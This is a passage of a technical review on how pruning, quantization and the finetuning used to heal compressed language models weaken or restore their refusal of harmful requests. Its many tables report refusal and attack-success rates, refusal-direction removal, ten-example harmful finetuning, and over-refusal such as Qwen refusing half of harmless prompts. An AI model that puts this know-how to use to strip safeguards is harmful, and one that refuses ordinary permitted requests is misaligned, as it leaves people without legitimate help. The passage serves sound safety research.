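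Quantization without training can also weaken safety, and how much depends on the combination of method and model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,067 questions that an aligned model would be likely to decline. They started with an existing collection, discarded questions that GPT-4o estimated were less than 50% likely to be declined, and then removed unsuitable ones by hand. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe and agreed with human experts 92% of the time.

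| Version | Safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| Refusal direction removed, 16 bits | 63.3% | not tested |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. Human readers also graded some of the Llama answers. They judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK version and 13.5% for the 2-bit QUIP# version. Another 6.3% of the QUIP# version's answers were gibberish.

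In one of this study's controls, the Llama with its refusal direction removed scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original, although human readers judged 37% of its written answers unsafe. This result is useful for anyone checking a healed model because it shows that a model can answer questions about safety correctly and still help with dangerous requests.

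### The same models before pruning, after pruning and after healing

Dhoka and colleagues worked with four aligned models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed two of the 16 layers from each of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, seven of the 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and four of the 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B. They chose cuts that clearly damaged the models but left some ability to measure. When they removed four layers from Llama, five of the six abilities they tracked fell to chance.

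The models refused between 66% and 97% of the 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% after it. They had not yet had any further training, so deleting layers caused the whole drop.

The researchers then healed each pruned model with LoRA on a mixture of six kinds of data: structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions. The safety data combined harmful requests from a public dataset with harmless instructions from Alpaca. Each model's unpruned original wrote all the answers, always choosing the most likely next token, so the healing data contained a refusal wherever the original refused a prompt, harmful or not.

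They compared several ways of dividing one million tokens among the six kinds. One gave each kind an equal share, or about 167,000 tokens of safety data. Another gave each kind a share in proportion to how much pruning had damaged that ability. A third used a planner, which ran 21 short trial heals and chose the mixture with the highest predicted recovery across all abilities. A "capped" version of the planner did not count recovery beyond the original model's score. They also ran a longer heal with equal shares on 4.48 million tokens, to match the planner's total training, including its trials.

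The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused, both averaged over three runs. The researchers published the harmless-prompt rate and a combined safety score for every mixture, but the unsafe-prompt rate for only some. The missing unsafe-prompt rates are calculated from the other two numbers and could be off by two or three points because of rounding.

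| Model | Equal shares | By damage | Planned | Planned, capped | Equal shares, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 / 16 | 79 / 15 | 65 / 9 | 67 / 9 | 83 / 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99 / 59 | 68 / 9 | 50 / 6 | same mixture | 98 / 52 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75 / 21 | 73 / 19 | 76 / 19 | 43 / 8 | 67 / 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79 / 16 | 75 / 12 | 80 / 15 | 83 / 16 | 83 / 16 |

Seventeen of these nineteen results are higher on unsafe prompts than the best pruned model's 51%. So healing on the original model's own answers generally restores refusal, at least when some of the prompts warrant it.

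The original Qwen model, released by Alibaba, refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, which makes it overcautious. Healing with equal shares restored both tendencies, and the longer run came even closer to the original's refusal rate on harmless prompts. The healed model therefore behaved much like the original, though a publisher might not want it to refuse so many harmless prompts.

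Pruning cut Qwen's refusal of unsafe prompts from 97% to somewhere between 29% and 51%. The planned healing mixture contained no safety tokens, and the healed model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Healing therefore lowered unsafe refusal by a point at most and may have raised it, but it didn't restore the original rate.

Healing without any safety data did leave the model able to tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones almost as well as it could before pruning. The original Qwen refused unsafe prompts 46 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Pruning shrank that gap to about 17 points, which means the pruned model was refusing with little regard to what the user had asked. Healing widened the gap to 44 points, but the model was also far more willing to answer both kinds of prompt. One plausible reason is that training on the other five kinds of data taught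 it to read requests properly again, but almost all the answers in that data were compliant.

The combined safety score hides this change, at 0.73 for the original Qwen and 0.72 for the version healed without safety data. If a model refuses a share U of unsafe prompts and a share H of harmless ones, its score is (U + 1 − H)/2. The score therefore depends only on the gap U − H, which was 0.46 in the original and 0.44 after healing. If both refusal rates rise or fall by the same amount, however large, the score stays the same.

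This probably also explains why the planner gave Qwen no safety data. Its goal was to raise the combined score, which other kinds of data were already doing, so safety examples would have looked like a waste of tokens. The combined score recovered to 99% of the original model's, so the plan worked by that measure. Anyone who selects a healing mixture or a checkpoint by such an average could make the same mistake without noticing.

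SmolLM2 changed similarly when healed with the capped planner. It refused 43% of unsafe prompts and 8% of harmless ones, compared with 75% and 21% after healing with equal shares. The uncapped planner used the same trial runs, but its model refused 76% and 19%, so a small change in the planner's objective moved unsafe refusal by 33 points.

The amount of safety data needed seems to vary between models. Applying the damage-based rule to the published test scores gives safety data roughly 5 or 6% of the tokens for each model, though the researchers used a separate set of questions, so the real shares may differ. Compared with equal shares, the rule lowered refusal of unsafe prompts by only 2 to 4 points on SmolLM2 and OLMo and by about 10 on Llama, but by about 31 on Qwen. The result may still have been better for Qwen, which refused 68% of unsafe prompts and only 9% of harmless ones, a wider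 gap than the original model's.

Within each family, every run started from the same pruned model, so these comparisons isolate the healing step well. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of safety data, because tokens taken from safety have to go to something else, and the planned mixtures also changed the shares of mathematics, function calling and other data. On Llama, the planner also changed which weights were trained. It fully retrained the last three layers instead of adding LoRA matrices to every layer, which may explain the 65% in the table as much as the data does. A cleaner experiment would replace the safety examples with an equal amount of neutral text and keep everything else the same.

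The phrase-matching rule used to count refusals at first missed those with a curly apostrophe, as in "I can’t", which is how Llama-3.2 writes them. Dhoka and colleagues fixed the rule and rescored all the answers, but the planner had already used the wrong scores to choose Llama's mixtures. Even the corrected rule found only 88% of the refusals that a human reader identified, so the true rates are probably a little higher. With 100 prompts of each kind, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is much less than the difference between 99% and 50% on Qwen but more than most of the differences on OLMo.

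It is also unclear whether larger models behave this way, because all four models tested are small. The experiments used one pruning method and only English prompts, and did not include adversarial attacks. Models this small may also comply with a dangerous request but give a useless answer, which phrase matching cannot detect.

### When quantization and training happen together

For quantized models, nobody has published an equally clean comparison of the three stages. The nearest evidence is from studies comparing quantization with and without training. In the first version of their study, Kharinaev and colleagues tested only methods without training and named quantization-aware training as a gap. They later expanded the study to 66 quantized variants and added two methods that train the model, STE and QLoRA. Models produced by either method were often less safe than those quantized without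 training, and sometimes less safe than models deliberately altered to remove their refusals.

The straight-through estimator (STE) is the usual technique for training through simulated rounding. QLoRA keeps the model frozen in 4 bits and trains LoRA matrices on top of it, typically on ordinary labels. That is close to how a third party with one GPU would heal a quantized model, so the poor result for QLoRA is worth taking seriously. But that result combines the effects of rounding, the training method and the training text. For example, finetuning a model on answers that always comply should make it more compliant at any precision.

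Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, came to the opposite conclusion, that quantization-aware training generally preserves safety better than quantization after training, provided the data are harmless. Before quantization, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful prompts and Gemma 7B Instruct with 9.2%. For the three methods that need training data, they used ten ordinary conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, ten examples that teach the model to adopt an obedient identity, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 at 4 bits.

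| Method | Training | Ordinary conversations | Obedient identity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | Finetuning as part of quantization | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | All weights, with simulated rounding | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | LoRA on a frozen 4-bit model | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The case against quantization without training rests largely on the 42.4% attack success rate of AWQ, which involves no finetuning, in the paper's main comparison. But AWQ was the only method tested under altered sampling settings chosen to provoke unsafe answers, and the uncompressed model complied with 25.1% of prompts under the same settings. A later comparison in the paper puts AWQ at 17.4%, apparently with ordinary sampling, almost the same as LLM-QAT and AQLM. On Gemma, AWQ was the safest of the four methods even with the altered settings, at 17.9% against 20.7% for LLM-QAT,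 25.3% for AQLM and 39.4% for QLoRA.

The two studies disagree much less when read this way. Both found QLoRA unusually unsafe. Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to think that training all the weights is safer or more dangerous than plain quantization. "Quantization-aware training" covers methods too different for a general ranking to mean much.

Neither study shows what the training step did by itself. That would require testing each model after rounding and again after training, with the same rounding method throughout. AWQ and QLoRA differ both in how they round and in whether they involve training, so either difference could explain the 25-point gap between 17.4% and 42.3%. The table does isolate the effect of the training data within each method, and ten bad examples were enough to raise attack success above 70% every time. Healing corpora usually contain thousands of examples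 and could easily include ten bad ones, though a few bad examples among thousands of good ones should have less effect than ten on their own.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's text gives 83.7% for LLM-QAT trained on harmful answers, while its table gives 71.2%. Ten conversations are also far too few to heal a model in the usual sense, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily refusal breaks during quantization than of how a normal healing run would end.

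Chhabra and Khalili found that AWQ left Llama 2's refusal direction almost unchanged at half the original size, with a similarity of 0.996. Chen and colleagues report that attack success for the same model and method rose from 0.3% to 10.5% at 8 bits, also half the original size. The two groups used different test conditions, but a model that keeps its refusal direction evidently may not refuse as reliably as before.

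If quantization does leave a model only just refusing harmful requests, further training may more easily make it comply. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that quantized models lose safety substantially more readily during finetuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding errors, which first shift the model's safety behaviour slightly and then distort the path that training takes. If this is right, most of the evidence about finetuning and refusal underestimates the risk for healed quantized models, because it comes from experiments on uncompressed ones.

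### Repairing refusal on purpose

Direct attempts to restore refusal show that it is often recoverable after compression. The simplest repair needs no training. Chhabra and Khalili took the refusal direction from the original model and slightly strengthened it in one layer of the pruned model's weights. With Llama 2 pruned by Wanda on general instructions, this cut the suffix attack's success rate by 41%, from about 24% to 14%. With magnitude pruning, attack success on plain prompts fell from 60% to about 48%, still three times the original model's rate. Accuracy on five ordinary tests changed by at most two percentage points.

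Quantization can also repair safety lost in finetuning. *Q-realign* (2026) observes that finetuning blurs a model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. The method adjusts each layer's quantization settings to restore that separation, without further finetuning the weights. The paper reports restoring the safety of a finetuned 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This would be convenient for a publisher who heals a pruned model and then quantizes it, because the repair would come after the last training run and before release.

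Chen and colleagues use more training. Their patch, also called Q-resafe, gives the same prompt to the original and the quantized model, and treats the original's answer w as preferred and the quantized model's answer l as rejected. It then trains the quantized model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard alignment method, whose loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log[q(w)/q₀(w)] − β · log[q(l)/q₀(l)] )

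Here q is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, q₀ is the probability it gave before the patch, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the original model's answer becomes more likely and the quantized model's answer less likely. If the two answers are identical, the terms cancel and the example has no effect. Distillation likewise leaves the student unchanged where it already matches the teacher.

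To limit side effects, the patch changes only the weights estimated to matter most for safety, based on each weight's size and gradient. Updating the top 60% reduced attack success on 4-bit Llama 2 to 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%, while updating only the top 20% left it at 13.9%. The method worked less well at very low precision. Attack success was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, compared with at least 25% and at least 37% for the unpatched models.

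The patch also allows a fairly clean before-and-after comparison of training on a quantized model. Llama 2 quantized with QLoRA complied with 42.3% of harmful prompts. Ordinary finetuning on the patching data lowered this to 26.9%, while DPO on the same data lowered it to 2.4%, the same as the full patch. For the LLM-QAT version, ordinary finetuning lowered the rate from 16.9% to 12.4%, and DPO lowered it to 1.5%. In both cases, the choice of training objective mattered more than whether the model received more training.

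Surprisingly, the researchers obtained the 1.8% without harmful prompts, using ordinary UltraChat conversations that seldom give a model any reason to refuse. Perhaps correcting the quantized model's general drift from the original also restores refusal. The pruned Qwen model, by contrast, still answered half of the unsafe prompts after healing on data without safety examples. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Qwen model had lost a quarter of its layers and was trained to imitate good answers without being penalised for the ones it gave while damaged.

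None of these three repairs has a published over-refusal rate. Chen and colleagues check usefulness with two general tests of answer quality, which contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a patched model could have become as overcautious as the original Qwen without the results showing it. Some evidence suggests that the patch does more than restore the original model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the 4-bit Llama 2 scored 7.1 after patching, compared with 6.65 before quantization, so the training had changed its ordinary answers as well as its refusals.

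## Why can harmless training data weaken refusal?

Researchers have studied ordinary finetuning far more than healing. A third party who heals a compressed model on Alpaca uses the same data and loss as someone who finetunes an intact model on it, so studies of ordinary finetuning may help explain why healing might weaken refusal, although nearly all of them use uncompressed models.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made the effect widely known. Qi, Zeng and colleagues finetuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a dataset that contains no attacks. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5. Finetuning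 on deliberately harmful examples weakened refusal more. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier alignment, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless.

### How large the effect is in newer models

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with a test set from the earlier work and GPT-4o mini as judge. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

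| Training on Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% / 68.6 | 7.3% / 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% / 55.0 | 63.6% / 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% / 68.2 | 4.5% / 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% / 28.0 | 57.9% / 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% / 65.3 | 9.1% / 71.7 |

Training on a hundred examples took only 25 weight updates. Llama's MMLU score fell by 14 points, so the training did general damage, but Qwen's fell by only 5 points while the success rate of attacks on it rose by 56. After all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28 on a test where guessing scores 25. A model this damaged may comply with a harmful request but give little useful help.

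LoRA preserved refusal much better than extra safety training beforehand did. Finetuning with LoRA on 100 examples did not weaken refusal, and on 5,000 examples Qwen's refusal stayed close to its starting level, though Llama's did not. To test extra safety training, Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on 10,000 additional refusals, which lowered attack success to 0%, but finetuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. With 256 additional refusals, attack success rose from 0% to 85.7%, which was worse than with no additional refusals.

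The topic of harmless training data is a poor predictor of how much it weakens refusal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned a Llama 2 base model themselves and then finetuned it with LoRA on single tasks. Attack success was 66.0% after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews. Long worked answers do not always do more harm than one-word labels, however. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 59.9% unsafe answers after film reviews and 52.2% after mathematics. *Q-realign* reports only 3.1% for the same chat model after LoRA training on Alpaca.

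These studies use different judges, prompts and training settings, so their percentages are not comparable. The settings affect the results. For example, when Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, the share of unsafe answers after ordinary finetuning rose from 53% to 80%. Their main results don't include scores from before finetuning, so they are better evidence of differences between settings than of the total effect of finetuning.

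### Refusal in the opening words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The opening words of an answer, such as "I cannot" or the first step of a procedure, therefore almost always determine whether it refuses or complies. If alignment training mainly changed the probabilities of those opening words, a small shift in them could turn a refusal into a compliant answer. Finetuning on ordinary instruction data would cause that shift, because nearly every answer in the data complies from the first word and the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of any other opening.

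Aligned models open their refusals in very similar ways. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions accounted for about 1% of answers.

Guo and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by making their finetuned models begin every answer with a fixed apology. Without changing any weights, this cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 additional refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. The opening words evidently matter, but they don't fully determine whether a model refuses. Forcing an apology also wouldn't work as a repair, because it would presumably spoil answers to harmless requests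 too.

If the opening of an answer were the main weak point, teaching a model to refuse later in its answer should help refusal survive finetuning. To teach this, Zhang and colleagues either placed a sentence of ordinary output before the safe answer or trained the model to recover after it had started to comply. They then finetuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions and retested them. Compared with plain fixed refusals, the inserted sentence lowered the share of harmful answers from 74.8% to 71.3% on Qwen2.5 7B but raised it from 79.8% to 88.1% on Llama 3 8B. The recovery training made little difference on any of the three models. These were base models aligned with only 1,000 harmful prompts, so a developer's much larger effort might produce deeper refusal that behaves differently.

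### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

Guo and colleagues propose that alignment builds a link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and that harmless finetuning damages the link but leaves the recognition intact. They looked for this link by measuring how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. Averaging over N prompts gives the matrix

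F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the log-probability of refusing responds to a small step in the most sensitive direction. After 100 Alpaca examples, this number rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer. For answers to science questions it rose only 1.2-fold.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the higher sensitivity may be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. The gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the model already gives the answer a probability near 1, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Finetuning made refusals much less likely, so the sensitivity should have risen whatever caused the drop.

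The same caution applies to their transplant experiment. For the same prompt, they copied the aligned model's internal signal after the last layer into the finetuned model, and recovered 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing at the first token. But after the last layer, the model only normalises the signal and converts it into token scores, so the transplanted signal almost completely determines the first token, wherever in the network the damage occurred.

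In a third, more informative test, Guo and colleagues converted the signal after every layer into token scores to see which words scored highest at each stage. In the finetuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, as they had before finetuning, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. Some part of the model was therefore still responding to the harmful request. The pruned Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed without safety data also fits this pattern, since it answered half of the unsafe prompts but still refused them far more often than harmless ones.

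*Q-realign*, by contrast, offers evidence that finetuning may weaken recognition itself. It measures recognition as the distance between the average internal signals for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread within each group. Finetuning reduced this ratio in most layers, and more so when the data included some harmful examples. However, two groups can move closer together and still be easy to separate, so a lower ratio doesn't prove that the model confuses them. The paper's other measure reads refusals directly from the middle layers, and it would fall whether finetuning had weakened recognition or the link between recognition and refusal. Possibly a little harmless training mostly breaks the link, and longer training or training on more harmful data also weakens recognition.

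### Refusal as a narrow habit

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to how developers teach refusal. If training pairs thousands of different harmful requests with nearly the same sentence, the model may learn that sentence as a habit with little connection to the rest of its language ability. They call this an outlier mode. In one test, they trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and separately with a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The initial gradients were also similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the irrelevant sentence, compared with 7.3 for safe answers written for each request.

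If this account is right, refusals that explain what is wrong with a request should last longer than fixed ones. The researchers trained three base models on each kind, then finetuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that got an answer rated 3 or higher on a 5-point harm scale, before and after the harmless finetuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Explained refusals |
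|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models with explained refusals ended up safer every time, but mostly because they had started safer. On Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 points with explained refusals and by 26 with fixed ones. On Mistral, the two increases were nearly equal. Explained refusals were clearly more durable only on Llama, and a second experiment on that model supports this result. After finetuning on school mathematics, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explained ones. How improbable the safety answers were under the original model also predicted their durability only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28 across all the settings. The wording of refusals seems to explain some of the weakening, but not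 most of it.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the most general explanation. Finetuning lowers the loss on new data, and nothing in that loss protects abilities the data does not exercise, so refusal can weaken along with other abilities. Abro and Tahir (2026) give an extreme example of forgetting in *Spectral Unforgetting*. After they finetuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

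If forgetting causes the loss of refusal, rehearsal, which mixes stored safety examples into the new training data, should prevent it. When Alssum and colleagues did this with mathematics training that had produced 66.0% attack success, the rate fell to 0.5%. But rehearsal would probably also help under the other explanations. Simple forgetting doesn't explain why just 25 updates removed most of Qwen's refusal but lowered its MMLU score by only 5 points, or why a handful of examples can restore refusal, as Guo and colleagues found.

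Their results suggest two stages. Early on, refusal collapses while most knowledge survives, which fits the explanations based on a damaged link or a changed opening. With thousands of examples, exam scores also fall, and LoRA, which prevented the early collapse, no longer gives full protection. Forgetting describes this later stage well. The explanations are compatible, and no experiment so far shows how much each contributes.

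### Harmless data that raises refusal, and safe data that lowers it

Harmless finetuning does not always make a model more compliant. Abro and Tahir trained all the weights of two models on each of three tasks: sentence puzzles (Winogrande), Wikipedia questions (WikiQA) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They measured refusal of harmful prompts on HarmBench and over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

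| Model and task | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0% → 81.0% | 2.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0% → 100.0% | 2.8% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0% → 99.5% | 2.0% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Winogrande | 88.0% → 75.5% | 8.0% → 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5% → 84.5% | 7.6% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5% → 79.0% | 7.6% → 4.0% |

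The two rates moved in the same direction in all six cases. Finetuning seems to have changed the models' general readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The direction depended on the model as well as the data, since the same Wikipedia questions made Qwen more cautious and Llama less cautious. Anyone who tested only harmful prompts would have concluded that the Qwen model trained on WikiQA had improved, although it had begun to refuse almost one in six harmless requests.

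Training on safe answers can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to finetune three smaller models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts.

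| Model | Original | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise on Llama was within the variation between runs, but the rises on Qwen and Gemma were consistent. A language model judge classed a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of sensitive history or of a role-play scenario. These answers are safe, but a weaker model that imitates them may learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop. Removing them from the training data made Llama and Qwen safer than the original models. Gemma still ended up more than twice as unsafe as before, so the boundary cases can't be the only cause for that model.

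This result seems to conflict with the evidence for explained refusals. In the multilingual experiment, short refusals were safer than nuanced answers, whereas in the outlier study, refusals that discussed the request were safer than fixed ones. This may be because the nuanced answers often weren't refusals at all, and because the multilingual study tested models directly after safety training, not after a further round of harmless finetuning. For a healing corpus, the safest reading is that an answer needs to decline clearly, whatever else it explains.

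### Does this carry over to healing?

Applying these experiments' results to healed models is an inference, strong enough to justify testing those models but not to predict how much a particular model's refusal behavior will change.

The finetuning experiments start with an intact model that refuses reliably, so harmless data can remove much of its refusal. Healing starts with a model that compression has already damaged. The pruned models of Dhoka and colleagues had lost much of their refusal, and healing generally restored some of it. Training that restores a model's ability to understand requests can also restore refusal, an effect that doesn't arise in an intact model. However, a compressed model makes larger errors on the healing corpus, so its gradients are larger and its weights will tend to move further. Models that were only quantized are closer to the finetuning case because they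 still have most of their refusal.

Healing recipes vary so much in the amount of training that they resemble different finetuning experiments. Guo and colleagues' LoRA run, with five passes through 5,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0002, most closely matches the Alpaca recipe of Kara laouar and colleagues, which processes twice as many examples at half the learning rate. If the comparison holds, attack success after healing could range from slightly above the original rate, as in Qwen, to several times that rate, as in Llama. Guo and colleagues' most dramatic result, from 100 examples, is less relevant because it came from training all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 5 to 50 times the rates that NVIDIA used for quantization-aware distillation.

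None of the experiments above tested healing on web pages. They all used questions or instructions with answers, which directly teach the model how to begin a reply. Web text contains few replies to users, so it should have less direct effect on how the model begins its replies. But it also gives the model no practice at refusing, so ordinary forgetting could still weaken refusal.

The largest difference is the teacher. One of Alssum and colleagues' methods comes close to healing with the original model as teacher. While training on mathematics, it adds a penalty for any difference between the last internal signal h(x) of the model and that of its aligned original, h₀(x):

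loss = cross-entropy + β · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The penalty applies only to the mathematics problems, so the model is never trained on a refusal. Attack success was nevertheless 2.7%, compared with 66.0% without the penalty. This supports the idea that a teacher can protect refusal even on a corpus with no harmful prompts. The setup differs from healing, however, because the student was undamaged and copied internal signals instead of output probabilities. For each of the three tasks, the main results also list exactly the same attack success for this method with clean data as with data that was 10% harmful, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

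The multilingual study is a counterexample, since its safe teacher produced less safe students. But those students were intact models learning from another company's model, and they had to replace their own way of refusing with one learned only from the teacher's written answers. A compressed model taught by its own original only has to return to its earlier behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also cite an anonymous conference submission in which copying a teacher's probabilities weakened safety more than copying its answers did. That finding would be strong evidence against distillation as a protection if it also held when the teacher is the student's own original.

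The risk of weakened refusal is probably highest when recovery finetuning uses compliant instruction data and a high learning rate, with no teacher and no safety examples. It should be lowest when the original model is the teacher and the training data includes some prompts that the original model refuses. Even in the first case, refusal could weaken only slightly, and over-refusal could rise instead.

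### Preventing the damage

The simplest protection is to include safety examples in the training data, and small amounts can be enough. Alssum and colleagues added 250 safety examples to 5,000 mathematics problems (5%). They stored the aligned model's raw output scores for each example and penalised the finetuned model for departing from them. They also tested a harder case in which 10% of the training data was harmful. In that case, they measured over-refusal with three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows their results for mathematics.

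| Method | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data | Mathematics score, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| Replayed safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Matching the aligned model's signals | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 20.4% |

Cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success in the harder case only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But training on safety examples also caused over-refusal, which reached 16.1% when the task was programming. Over-refusal reached 23.5% with Lisa, another method that uses safety data. Matching the aligned model's signals kept over-refusal at 3% or lower on every task, perhaps because it doesn't train the model further on refusals. This method was more fragile in other ways, as attack success rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data, and the mathematics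 score on Mistral 7B fell from 49.8% to 36.6%.

These results support combining a teacher with a modest number of safety examples when healing a model. The examples should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model is trained to answer as well as to refuse. The right amount has to be found by testing, since about 5% was not enough to restore the pruned Qwen model's original refusal rate.

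Adding safety data can also reduce a model's ordinary ability, but reported losses differ widely. Peng and colleagues report that mixing safety examples into the training data cut unsafe answers from 52.5% to 19.4% on Llama 2, averaged over three tasks, while task accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 65.5%. When Alssum and colleagues tested the same method, mathematics accuracy fell by only one point. A large loss of accuracy is therefore probably due more to the details of the set-up than to an unavoidable trade-off between safety and accuracy.

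### Repairing it afterwards

Refusal can also return quickly after training. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in models finetuned on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough for models finetuned on 5,000. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one of the four repaired Llama versions with reported scores lost 10.6 points on a yes-or-no reading test. Their main results don't include an over-refusal rate. This is a serious gap because a model can learn a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, so a very quick recovery might mean that it can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it has become more likely to refuse in general.

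A pruned model may also need more than 50 examples. An intact model probably still has the components that recognise harmful requests, so the examples only have to reconnect them, but pruning may have removed some of those components. The repair needs so little data that anyone who heals a model could try it, as long as they then test both kinds of refusal.

*Q-realign* makes the repair during quantization. It first runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original aligned model and fits a simple linear classifier at each layer, with weights w and offset b, so that w·h + b is positive when the internal signal h comes from a harmful prompt. Then it quantizes the finetuned model and adjusts the scaling and clipping of each layer to satisfy two aims. For harmless prompts, the layer's output should stay as close as possible to what it was before quantization. For harmful prompts, the method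 minimises

log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

which pushes the signal further onto the harmful side of the boundary. It needs harmful prompts but no written refusals.

For Llama 2 7B Chat finetuned on Alpaca with 5% harmful examples, the method reduced the harmful score from 40.4% to 7.9%. With 20% harmful examples, the score fell from 51.0% to 11.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases. These tests used 8 bits per weight, and coarser 4-bit rounding leaves less room for such adjustments. Clean Alpaca had hardly harmed this model, so almost all the evidence for the method comes from deliberately contaminated data. The paper's main results also don't measure over-refusal. A harmless question about poisons or weapons could easily fall on the harmful side of the boundary, and the method would then push it further in.

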